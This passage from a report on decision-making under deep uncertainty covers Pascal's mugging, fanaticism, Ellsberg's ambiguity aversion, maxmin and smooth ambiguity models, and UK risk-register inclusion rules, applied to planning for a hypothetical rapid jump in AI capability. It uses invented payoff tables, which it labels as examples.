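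But this assumes that the unit is certain to arrive. Climate policy only changes the odds of various temperatures, much as preparing for a jump would only change the odds of various outcomes. Millner shows that the infinity can then return. If the probability density of extreme temperatures falls with the square of temperature, and damage rises with the square of temperature as in Nordhaus's own model, expected welfare is finite only when η is below 1.5. With a steeper damage function that Weitzman proposed, the limit is 1.15. At the usual value of 2, expected welfare is not finite with either damage function.

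Millner accepts the objection to unlimited desperation. He shows that a more flexible family of utility functions keeps welfare finite and, for plausible values, makes the tail fairly unimportant. How bad a society should consider a catastrophe to be remains an ethical question, and surveys might not settle it. Millner proves that total welfare can fall without limit even if each individual's utility cannot, because the most risk-averse people, however few, can dominate the total. He also notes that the standard calculation averages over the people who are alive, so it is poorly suited to catastrophes that kill people.

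Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its details. Planners who give the fat-tailed model even a small weight still have some reason to worry about extreme outcomes, because the average of a fat-tailed distribution and a thin-tailed one is also fat-tailed.

Even a limited loss can be large enough to outweigh a dispute about its probability. If the loss in the invented example were $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, the break-even probability of the $2 billion measure would fall from 20% to 0.1%. The most sceptical expert's estimate would then equal the break-even probability, and all the other experts would have to support the measure.

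### Pascal's mugging

People can justify a measure at any probability, however small, by assuming a large enough loss. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a short dialogue, under a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him many times the money the next day. Pascal refuses. He sees perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times the money, but a far lower chance of getting back 2,000 times the money, because he doubts the mugger has that much.

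The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise, however generous. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. That gives Pascal an expected return of 100 happy days, and he hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mugging involves only finite quantities, so it is a separate problem from the infinite loss in the dismal theorem. Pascal is safe as long as he finds bigger promises less believable. He loses his wallet because he lets the mugger name the prize after hearing the probability. A planner makes the same mistake if they let an advocate answer each doubt about a disaster's likelihood by adding more future generations to the loss.

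Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* supports rounding down to zero in some cases because the evidence for very low probabilities can be so weak. Weitzman drew the opposite conclusion from weak evidence. In his model, the vaguer the probability of a catastrophe, the more reason a cautious person has to take it into account.

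Other philosophers think ignoring small probabilities is worse than taking them seriously. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) uses "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a guaranteed modest one. In Harris's *Summary* of the paper, a donor with £1,500 can either buy malaria nets, which will probably save a life, or fund computer simulations of brains, which are probably physically impossible but would be enormously valuable if they worked. A fanatic would choose the simulations if their potential value were high enough.

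Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has several unwelcome consequences. People who reject it must turn down trades that look attractive. They must either treat pairs of gambles with the same structure differently or give absurd importance to tiny differences in probability. Their choices can also depend on events they cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. For example, if they avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on the value a world can have, the value of helping people today depends on how close past happiness has brought the world to that limit.

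### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every position between these views is uncomfortable. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap seems sensible because it offers far more life for little extra risk. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. It fails, and the person dies that night.

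Anyone who wants to avoid this outcome must either refuse some trade along the way, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who does neither has to accept the final ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.

Timid people can be strangely cautious. Suppose 10 billion happy years is already close to the most that extra life can be worth to someone, and this person must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives them 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives them 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. They could choose the first just to avoid the extra second of misery.

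The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, though every prize is finite. This creates a problem for reckless people, who would swap whatever prize they win for another play. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak further assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, to any guaranteed finite reward.

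### Why cut-offs are arbitrary

If a planner ignores every scenario below a fixed probability, whether a risk gets ignored depends on how finely the planner divides up the future. Suppose the cut-off is 1%, and the experts agree on a 6% chance of a rapid jump in the next six years. Treated as one scenario, the jump belongs in the plan. If the planner splits it by year and by whether an American or a Chinese company gets there first, there are 12 scenarios with an average probability of 0.5%. If each is close to that average, the planner ignores all of them, although the total risk is the same.

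Beckstead and Thomas give an even starker case. A 50% chance of ten happy years is obviously worth having, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. Someone who ignored every outcome with a probability below the cut-off would ignore them all.

A better version of the rule ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed total probability at each end, except to break ties. Splitting a scenario into several less likely ones then makes no difference, because the total stays the same. However, the rule still gives odd results near the cut-off. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls just below the cut-off would be no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it.

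A planner also has to decide whose outcomes to include in the ranking. If ten government agencies each ignore an independent 0.9% risk of a disaster, the government as a whole faces an 8.6% chance of at least one. The same problem arises when some official risk assessments exclude risks below a minimum likelihood.

### Does the objection apply to AI?

Most published estimates of the probability of rapid AI progress are in the percent range, far above the probabilities that philosophers disagree about ignoring. Even 0.1%, the most sceptical figure in the invented example, is 10 trillion times the probability that Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise. A government that prepares for a 2% risk of a $500 billion loss is doing roughly what people do when they insure their homes. It doesn't need to be a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense or assume that the stakes are unlimited.

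A sceptic could answer that an estimate in percent may be no better founded than one in quadrillionths. Forecasters tend to choose round figures, and someone who had never thought about the subject might say 1% just to sound cautious. But a sceptic who thinks the real chance is one in a million can use the same formula, and will find that this chance is far below the threshold of one in 2,000 for even the $5 million measure. The disagreement is then an ordinary one about the evidence for p, and a special rule about tiny probabilities would not resolve it.

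Very small probabilities do arise when planners estimate how much difference one measure would make. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) relies on plausible facts about the long-term future rather than on magical powers, and on the tiny chance that an everyday act, such as buying a stranger a pint, could affect that future. Someone might similarly object that the case for a small research grant relies on a tiny chance of making a difference. If a jump has a 10% probability and the grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the resulting damage, the grant has a one-in-10-million chance of making a difference.

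The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* page compares work on such causes with voting, which few people call a mugging even though one person's chance of deciding the result is also tiny. The comparison works best when many small contributions add up to a large one. A thousand grants that each remove 0.002% of the loss together remove 2%, as much as each measure in the invented example. A funder who applied a cut-off to each grant separately could reject all of them while approving one programme that did the same work. The comparison is weaker for a lone project that nobody would follow up.

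Redescribing a measure can even change whether its benefit passes a cut-off. If a jump comes, one measure is certain to remove 2% of the loss and another has a 2% chance of removing all of it, so their expected benefits are equal. But if the jump has a probability of 2%, the first measure has a 2% chance of helping and the second has a 0.04% chance. A planner with a 1% cut-off would count the benefit of the first and ignore the second.

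### When preparation does harm

Preparing for a jump can also have extreme consequences. A government that gives itself emergency powers over data centres might misuse them or act on a false alarm. A crash programme to protect one country's leading developer might push a rival into taking more risks. If a measure has a probability q of causing an additional loss H, its break-even probability becomes:

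p > (C + qH) / (rL)

If the $200 million measure has a 0.1% chance of causing a separate $500 billion disaster, its expected cost rises by $500 million and its break-even probability rises from 2% to 7%. The same risk would raise the $5 million measure's break-even probability from 0.05% to just over 5%, so a low price alone does not make a measure low-regret.

Weitzman asked how climate policy should compare the tail risk of climate change with those of nuclear power, geoengineering and storing carbon in the ocean floor. If expected losses were infinite, there would be no answer, because acting and not acting could both be infinitely bad. Limiting the losses makes the comparison possible, provided the planner applies the same limits to both options.

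If a measure slows AI development, C should include the cost of delaying medical treatments and economic growth, even in futures where no jump would have come. If the $200 million measure also caused delays that permanently lost $1.8 billion of benefits, its total cost would be $2 billion. The break-even probability would then be 20%, and none of the estimates from 0.1% to 10% would justify the measure.

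Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off can exclude a measure's possible harm while still counting its benefit. A planner who ignores probabilities below 1% would count a 3% chance of a jump but not a 0.1% chance that the preparation backfires. The $200 million measure then seems justified, because the chance of a jump exceeds the 2% threshold, but including the backfire risk would raise that threshold to 7%.

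## How can one choose when the probability is disputed?

A planner who has worked out a measure's break-even probability still needs to know whether the true probability is above or below it. When experts' estimates fall on both sides, the planner can settle on one figure anyway or use a decision rule that doesn't need one. Decision theorists have argued for more than sixty years about whether such rules are rational. Much of the argument goes back to two thought experiments about urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961).

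### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, each either red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the proportion in the other. A person names a colour, draws one ball from either urn and wins $100 if the colour is right. Most people would rather draw from the 50–50 urn, whether they are betting on red or on black.

No probabilities can justify avoiding the unknown urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. Someone who avoids it when betting on red must think that red has less than a 50% chance there. Black must then have more than a 50% chance, which is a reason to choose the unknown urn when betting on black.

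The better-known experiment uses a single urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer "red" to "black" but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", in both cases picking the bet with a known chance of winning. These choices violate the sure-thing principle, a central axiom of the theory of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball pays nothing on both of the first two bets and $100 on both of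 the others, so anyone who prefers "red" to "black" should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

Ellsberg described this behaviour as deliberate and orderly, not confused. He had put the choices to some of the leading decision theorists of the day, and several, including Savage, kept their preferences after seeing that they broke the axioms. People act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, but they don't expect the worst.

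Economists now call this ambiguity aversion, and *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes it as ubiquitous in the real world. Experiments have mostly confirmed it for bets that can win money. When bets can only lose money, some studies find that most people prefer the unknown odds, which complicates any attempt to base disaster planning on how people naturally choose.

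### A payoff table for a rapid jump

In a hypothetical example, a government has three options. It can wait and keep its present arrangements. It can prepare by paying for better security, monitoring and emergency plans. Or it can adopt full emergency measures now, which disrupts the economy but gives the most protection. AI progress may level off, continue at its present rate, or jump.

| Option | Plateau | Continued progress | Rapid jump |
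|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 8 | −60 |
| Prepare | 7 | 9 | −25 |
| Full | −15 | −5 | −10 |

The payoffs are utilities, meaning that they already include how much the government dislikes taking risks with known odds. If the government has a single probability p(s) for each future s (a prior), the expected utility of an option a is:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Savage gave the main argument for choosing the option with the highest expected utility. He proved that people whose preferences satisfy his axioms choose as if they assigned each event a single probability and maximised expected utility.

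Suppose the government leaves the rapid jump out of its plan and gives the other two futures equal weight. Wait then has an expected utility of 9, Prepare 8 and Full −10, so the government waits. If it includes the jump with probability p and splits the rest equally, the expected utilities are:

- Wait: 9 − 69p
- Prepare: 8 − 33p
- Full: −10

Wait is best if p is below 2.8%, Prepare is best between 2.8% and 54.5%, and Full is best above that. The 2.8% threshold depends on splitting the remaining probability equally between a plateau and continued progress. If the only alternative to a jump were a plateau, the threshold would be 7.9%. If the only alternative were continued progress, Prepare would beat Wait at any p, because it does slightly better even without a jump.

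How the planner combines forecasts can by itself determine the choice between Prepare and Wait. The five estimates combined earlier have a mean of 10.6%, which favours Prepare, but their median (2%) and geometric mean of odds (2.7%) both favour Wait.

A government loses 2.8 units of expected utility if it waits when the right figure is 10.6%, ten times the 0.28 units it loses if it prepares when the right figure is 2%. A planner who can't decide between the mean and the median therefore has a reason to prepare without departing from expected utility.

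Ellsberg objected that expected utility treats well-founded and poorly founded probabilities alike. A 2% estimate based on a century of flood records leads to the same decision as a 2% estimate that is the median of five guesses. Giving every future equal weight doesn't help a planner who has no probabilities at all, because the weights depend on how the futures are divided. Adding the rapid jump to the table as a third future would raise its probability from zero to one in three, and then splitting "plateau" into an early and a late plateau would lower it to one in four.

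### Rules that use no probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for situations in which no prior exists or nobody knows it. Maximin tells the planner to find the worst payoff of each option and choose the option whose worst payoff is highest:

choose a to maximise min over s of u(a, s)

Minimax regret, which Savage introduced in 1951, compares each payoff with the best one available in the same future. The shortfall is the regret, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest:

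regret(a, s) = max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)

For example, if AI progress levels off, Wait is the best option, with a value of 10. Prepare has a value of 7 and therefore a regret of 3, while Full has a value of −15 and a regret of 25.

| Option | Worst payoff without the rapid jump | Worst payoff with it | Largest regret without the rapid jump | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | −60 | 1 | 50 |
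| Prepare | 7 | −25 | 3 | 15 |
| Full | −15 | −15 | 25 | 25 |

If the plan omits the rapid jump, maximin, minimax regret and expected utility with equal weights all select Wait. If the plan includes it, maximin selects Full and minimax regret selects Prepare. Including the jump therefore changes the choice under these two rules without anyone having to estimate its probability.

Maximin is extremely pessimistic. Full's payoff is 22 lower than Prepare's if progress levels off and 14 lower if it continues, but a maximin planner would still choose Full if the chance of a jump were one in a billion. Maximin also gives no way to choose among the three options if the planner adds a future in which each has a payoff of −100, because all three then have the same worst payoff. Adding that future would not affect minimax regret, because no option has any regret in a future where nothing helps. This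 is much of minimax regret's appeal for planners who worry about catastrophes, some of which may be beyond anyone's control.

But the choice under minimax regret depends on which options are considered. Suppose an official adds a fourth option, in which the state seizes every large data centre in the country and runs all AI development itself. Its payoff is −100 if AI progress levels off or continues, and 20 if there is a jump. The best available payoff in a jump rises from −10 to 20, so the regret of each existing option in that future rises by 30. The largest regret is now 80 for Wait, 45 for Prepare and 30 for Full. The seizure has a largest regret of 110, so nobody following the rule would choose it, but adding it changes the choice from Prepare to Full.

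It's hard to see why an option that the government rejects should change its ranking of the others. The seizure would maximize expected utility only if the chance of a jump were above 75%. Officials who wanted the full emergency footing could get it by adding a more drastic option to the list. Expected utility and maximin don't have this weakness, because an option's score doesn't depend on the other options.

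### A range of probabilities

Planners usually know more than maximin assumes. They may not be able to defend a single probability of a jump, but they may agree that it lies between 0.5% and 10%. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this kind of partial knowledge into a decision rule. They start from Ellsberg's unknown urn and suggest that a person who has too little information to form one prior considers a set of them, C. The person then values each option at its lowest expected utility across the set:

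V(a) = min over p in C of EU(a, p)

If the probability of a jump could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, the lowest expected utility is 2.1 for Wait, 4.7 for Prepare and −10 for Full. The government chooses Prepare because its lowest value is the highest of the three. It would still do so if it also knew nothing about how the remaining probability divides between plateau and continued progress. The lowest values would then be 1.2 for Wait and 3.8 for Prepare.

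Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, as Savage did for expected utility. Under the standard independence axiom, if you prefer f to g, you should also prefer a mixture of f and any third option to the same mixture of g and that option. They require this only when the third option has the same outcome in every future, because mixing with anything else can act as a hedge. For example, betting on either red or black from the unknown urn is risky, but tossing a fair coin to pick the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the urn. Under another of their axioms, a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Together with a few conventional assumptions, these axioms hold exactly when the person chooses by the formula above.

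The rule is ordinary expected utility if the set contains only one prior, and maximin if it contains every possible prior. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of set, and in the payoff table only the highest probability in the set matters. Wait and Prepare both do worse as p rises, so their expected utility is always lowest at the top of the range. If a sceptic lowered the bottom from 0.5% to zero, the choice would not change. If one more expert said 60% and the planner widened the range to include it, the choice would move from Prepare to Full, whatever everyone else thought.

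Ellsberg had proposed something less extreme. His rule takes a best estimate as well as a range, and a number ρ (rho) between 0 and 1 for the planner's confidence in the estimate:

value of a = ρ · (expected utility at the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) · (lowest expected utility in the range)

If the planner's best estimate is 2% and the range runs up to 10%, Prepare is the better choice unless the planner is more than about 90% confident in the 2%. Few people who have followed the disagreement over AI forecasts would claim to be that confident in any one number. However, the rule doesn't specify how to set ρ, so a planner can reach either Wait or Prepare by adjusting it.

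### Weighting the experts

Another objection to maxmin expected utility is that it does not separate what people believe from how they feel about not knowing. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) set out to separate the two in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. If one ministry uses a range of 0.5% to 10% and another uses 0.5% to 5%, an observer cannot tell whether the first has seen more alarming evidence or is more cautious. If the range stands for belief alone, every ministry that uses the rule has the same extreme attitude towards not knowing, since each considers only the worst case in its range.

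Their alternative suits a planner with several advisers. One of the examples that Klibanoff and colleagues give is a manager who asks several experts about a venture's chance of success, gets different numbers, and has some view of how credible each expert is. The value of an option is:

V(a) = Σ μ(i) · φ(EU(a, pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is expert i's probability, μ(i) (mu) is the weight the planner gives to expert i being right, and the function φ (phi) represents the planner's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, only the weighted average of the experts' probabilities matters, and the planner maximises ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as expected utility rises, a low expected utility under one expert's probability counts against a plan more than an equally high one under another's counts in its favour, and the planner is ambiguity averse. One convenient form is φ(x) = −(1/α) ·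 e^(−αx), where a larger α (alpha) means more ambiguity aversion.

Suppose two equally credible experts put the chance of a jump at 0.5% and 4.5%. The last two columns give the certain payoff that the planner would value as much as each option.

| Option | Expected utility at 0.5% | Expected utility at 4.5% | No aversion | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8.66 | 5.90 | 7.28 | 7.18 | 7.09 |
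| Prepare | 7.84 | 6.52 | 7.18 | 7.15 | 7.13 |

The average estimate is 2.5%, so a planner who is neutral about ambiguity waits. The value of Wait depends more on which expert is right than the value of Prepare does, so it falls faster as the planner's ambiguity aversion, α, increases. Once α passes about 0.14, the planner prepares. As α grows without limit, the model approaches maxmin expected utility over the experts' estimates.

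The effect is small in this example and changes the decision only because the average is so close to the 2.8% threshold. With the five earlier estimates, the mean already favours Prepare. A planner who considered only the highest estimate, 40%, would also choose Prepare, so no amount of ambiguity aversion changes the decision. In that case, the choice between the mean and the median matters much more than the planner's attitude to ambiguity.

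To use the smooth ambiguity model, a planner who cannot name the probability of a jump has to name an exact probability that each expert is right, and Ellsberg's problem can come up again at that level. Klibanoff and colleagues assume that people would bet on which prior is correct as ordinary expected-utility maximisers, although such a bet may feel as uncertain as a draw from the unknown urn. The economist Larry Epstein raised this sort of objection in 2010 with new thought experiments in Ellsberg's style. Klibanoff and colleagues replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that their theory handles the experiments naturally, and that the examples show some of its strengths compared with maxmin expected utility.

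Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the smooth model a new foundation. They study a special case in which the decision maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. That assumption is reasonable for an urn that people can draw from repeatedly, but it fits a rapid jump in AI poorly, since the jump may happen once or never.

### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

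In 1961, the statistician Howard Raiffa argued against Ellsberg's choices by adding a fair coin toss to the bets on the 90-ball urn. Under plan A, you bet on "red" if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Under plan B, you bet on "black" if it lands heads and on "red or yellow" if it lands tails. People with the usual preferences like plan A's bet better whichever way the coin lands, so they should prefer plan A. But whatever colour the ball turns out to be, each plan has exactly a 50% chance of paying $100. Ellsberg replied that adding the coin changed the problem, because the people he was describing had to choose one bet without a coin toss.

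Later critics focused on decisions made in stages, where ambiguity aversion seems harder to defend. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. One of their examples, adapted to the 90-ball urn, concerns money already spent. Before the draw, a bettor can buy a $30 bet that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. The bettor then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black.

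A bettor who uses maxmin expected utility and considers any number of black balls from 0 to 60 possible will pay the $30 fee. "Black or yellow" has an expected value of $66.67 however many balls are black, or $36.67 after the fee, compared with $33.33 for "red" without it. The bettor therefore plans to pay and, if the ball isn't yellow, to bet on black. If the fee were $35, the same bettor would not pay and would bet on red. The choice between red and black involves the same information and prizes in both cases, but the bettor chooses differently because of a fee that neither bet would recover.

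This assumes that the bettor sticks to the plan. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the bettor might instead update every prior and apply the rule again. The chance of red is then at least one in three, while the chance of black could be zero, so the bettor abandons the plan and bets on red. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, and it can leave people worse off whatever happens. For example, the bettor might have a choice between a free ticket for "red or yellow" and a $1 ticket that adds the right to switch from red to black once it is clear that the ball isn't yellow. The bettor pays the dollar, intending to switch, but then keeps red and ends up with the free ticket's winnings minus a dollar.

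Bettors who foresee their own change of mind can avoid this, but they may then pay to avoid information. The government in the payoff table could do the same. Suppose it is sure the chance of a jump is 2%, so it plans to wait. A new AI test is due, and its result is equally likely to be high or low. Some experts think a high score would mean a jump is coming, while others think it would mean the easy gains are used up. After either result, the chance of a jump could be anything from 0% to 4%, but the chance after a high score and the chance after a low score must average 2%.

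A government that uses maxmin expected utility will therefore choose Prepare whether the score is high or low, because 4% is above the threshold in both cases. Before the test, it values Wait at 7.62 and Prepare at 7.34, so it would give up as much as 0.28 units to prevent the test. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this particularly odd because economists introduced ambiguity to describe a lack of reliable information, which ought to make new information more welcome.

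Defenders of ambiguity aversion have proposed several solutions. Hanany and Klibanoff suggest updating beliefs in whatever way preserves the original plan, even if that means discarding the priors that would upset it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. In the example with the fee, a bettor who had paid would have to believe the chance of black was between one in three and two in three, while one who had not paid could put it as low as zero, although both had learned the same thing about the ball.

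Another partial remedy, from Epstein and Martin Schneider, is to start with a larger set of priors, built so that later choices agree with earlier ones. In the example of the AI test, the government would have to allow from the start for any jump probability between 0% and 4%. It would then choose Prepare both before and after the test. But it would have to act as if it doubted the 2% it was sure of. The remedy also works only if the planner knows in advance what information will arrive and in what order, which is difficult in a field where new tests appear every few months.

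Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts that such behaviour occurs but denies that it discredits the theories, because he thinks it results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. A government that declines the test gives up the information it would provide, but can be sure of carrying out its plan. People make a similar trade-off when they leave their credit cards at home. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected that comparison, arguing that a craving is a fact about a person's body, while people can change how they handle uncertainty after reflecting on it.

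Public bodies may also have reasons to care about more than the outcomes that are still possible. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020) gives the example of health care, where policy makers may care about how they reach a decision. A ministry that promised parliament it would follow a plan has a reason to keep to it that the bettor at the urn doesn't have.

Planners can use the Bayesian method to apply and update a prior, but not to choose the one they start with. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, grant that the method leaves basic questions unanswered, such as what makes beliefs reasonable, and they credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and others with drawing attention to this. A government that adopts 2% as its prior will make consistent decisions, but that is no evidence that 2% is right. If the chance of a jump is really 10%, the government will keep waiting when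 it would do better to prepare.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiments as a sensible habit misapplied. On their account, caution about unknown odds is rational when an opponent can influence them, as when a stranger who offers a bet on an urn may have filled it. People carry this caution over to experiments in which nobody can rig the odds.

A foreign intelligence service that wants to steal a powerful model can choose the moment when the model's protection is weakest, so the people guarding it have good reason to plan for the worst case. Forecasters with something to gain are a different problem. Companies have a reason to exaggerate the chance of a rapid jump, as sceptics point out, but they also have a reason to play it down, to avoid regulation. The sensible response is to correct each estimate for its source's incentives, which could lower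 the planner's probability as easily as raise it.

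## How do institutions decide which extreme scenarios to include?

If a government left a rapid AI capability jump out of its payoff table, several decision rules would lead it to wait. Few governments apply these rules formally, but all of them list the emergencies they plan for. If a scenario fails the test for inclusion, no one compares the options for dealing with it. These tests are based on a minimum likelihood, a time limit, plausibility, or how badly prepared the country is.

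### The UK's floor and horizon

The UK government keeps a classified list of the most serious risks to the country, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and publishes a less sensitive version, the National Risk Register. Departments and local emergency planners use the assessment to write response plans. For each risk, the responsible department describes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

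The department then estimates how likely the scenario is and scores its harm to human welfare, the economy, essential services and four other areas. Officials plot the results on a matrix of likelihood against impact to help them decide which risks need their own plans and which can share general ones.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, state that the NSRA excludes emerging risks beyond a two-year horizon or below a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year. That matches an older version of the rules. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a Cabinet Office description of the method, apparently from 2019, which required a credible possibility of the risk occurring within two years. In general, this meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For deliberate attacks, credible evidence of intent, capability and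 vulnerability was enough. (The document also gives the floor as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million and evidently a slip for 0.001%.)

The government now assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. It keeps the two-year period for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed the longer period when it appeared in the 2023 register. The 2026 guide gives no minimum likelihood, and its lowest band covers everything below 0.2%, though the classified assessment may still set a minimum.

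Even the old floor would have excluded very few forecasts of a rapid jump. A forecast of 0.1% in the next year would have been 100 times the floor. The time horizon matters more than the floor. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of a jump in the first year and, as long as none has happened, 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% in the next four. The total chance is 3% over two years and about 19% over five, so the longer horizon moves the jump up a band on the register's scale.

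The astronomer Lord Rees argued in a House of Lords debate that a two-year horizon was too short for engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, since these threats may be rising every year. He suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). The NSRA once looked that far ahead, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, so ministers can choose to change the horizon.

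The older rules also let officials set a risk aside if they lacked the evidence to assess it. Officials could have treated a dispute between experts as missing evidence and excluded a rapid jump, however high anyone's estimate was. The 2023 method, described in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, handles disputes better by giving each score a confidence rating and using lines on the matrix to show the uncertainty. If experts' estimates of the chance of a jump within five years ran from 0.1% to 10%, the line would cross four of the five likelihood bands, and readers would at least see that the position of the dot meant very little.

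### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government classifies AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Its risk register has individual entries only for acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. AI is covered in the government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), along with climate change and 24 other risks. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister, Dan Jarvis, pointed to AI's existing place among the chronic risks.

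The next register, published in July 2026, added seven risks: interference in democracy, a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a failure of digital resilience, a cyberattack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. None is a rapid jump in AI capability or a loss of control over AI. The accompanying guide describes AI mainly as making other risks worse, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

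This treatment suits the slow spread of AI through the economy, but a jump that takes months is not gradual. A jump would cause harm indirectly, for example if someone used a stolen model to attack a water company, so it isn't an emergency in itself either. The UK government requires departments to show how AI and other chronic risks affect the acute risks they are responsible for, so a department could raise its estimate for cyberattacks because a jump might come. But the guide doesn't describe a jump that worsens a dozen acute risks in the same month, when the departments would all be asking for the same few technical experts.

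The register already includes "Disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, with a likelihood of 5–25% and up to half the population falling ill. Past pandemics give some basis for that likelihood, but no such record exists for AI capability jumps. Officials could still describe a jump's consequences without knowing which company or training method would produce it, just as the register describes the consequences of Disease X without identifying the pathogen.

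### Return periods and stress tests

Engineers can often reverse the procedure. They choose a probability first, then work out how severe an event it implies. A flood with a return period of T years has a 1/T chance of happening or being exceeded in any one year, so its chance of happening at least once in n years is:

1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ

A 100-year flood has a 26% chance of occurring within 30 years. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the Delta Commission recommended that sea defences in the most populous part of the country withstand a water level expected on average once every 10,000 years. The Safety Assessment Principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation use the same figure for earthquakes and other natural hazards at nuclear sites.

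Tide records cover far less than 10,000 years, so engineers fit a curve to them and extend it, and reasonable curves can give very different estimates for the rarest events. The nuclear regulator therefore requires conservative estimates and a check that a slightly worse event would not cause a disproportionately worse accident. The check makes the exact probability less important. A developer could do the same for AI by asking whether its security would fail completely if a model turned out somewhat more capable than expected. Planners can't use the return period for AI, because they have no record of past jumps from which to estimate the size of a 10,000-year one.

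Bank supervisors often choose stress scenarios without assigning them a probability. In its 2009 principles, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision called for "severe but plausible" scenarios, after finding that many banks' tests before the financial crisis had assumed shocks that were too mild and too short. The US Federal Reserve's 2013 rules for designing scenarios were more specific. Unemployment in its severely adverse scenario would generally rise by 3 to 5 percentage points, or to at least 10% if it started low, in line with severe recessions since the Second World War.

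The Federal Reserve sets the recession scenario in its stress test, so a bank can't avoid the test by arguing that the recession is improbable. This is a practical way to deal with a disputed probability, and an AI regulator with the necessary powers could do the same. But it would have to defend the severity of its scenario without a history of comparable events.

### Impact and preparedness

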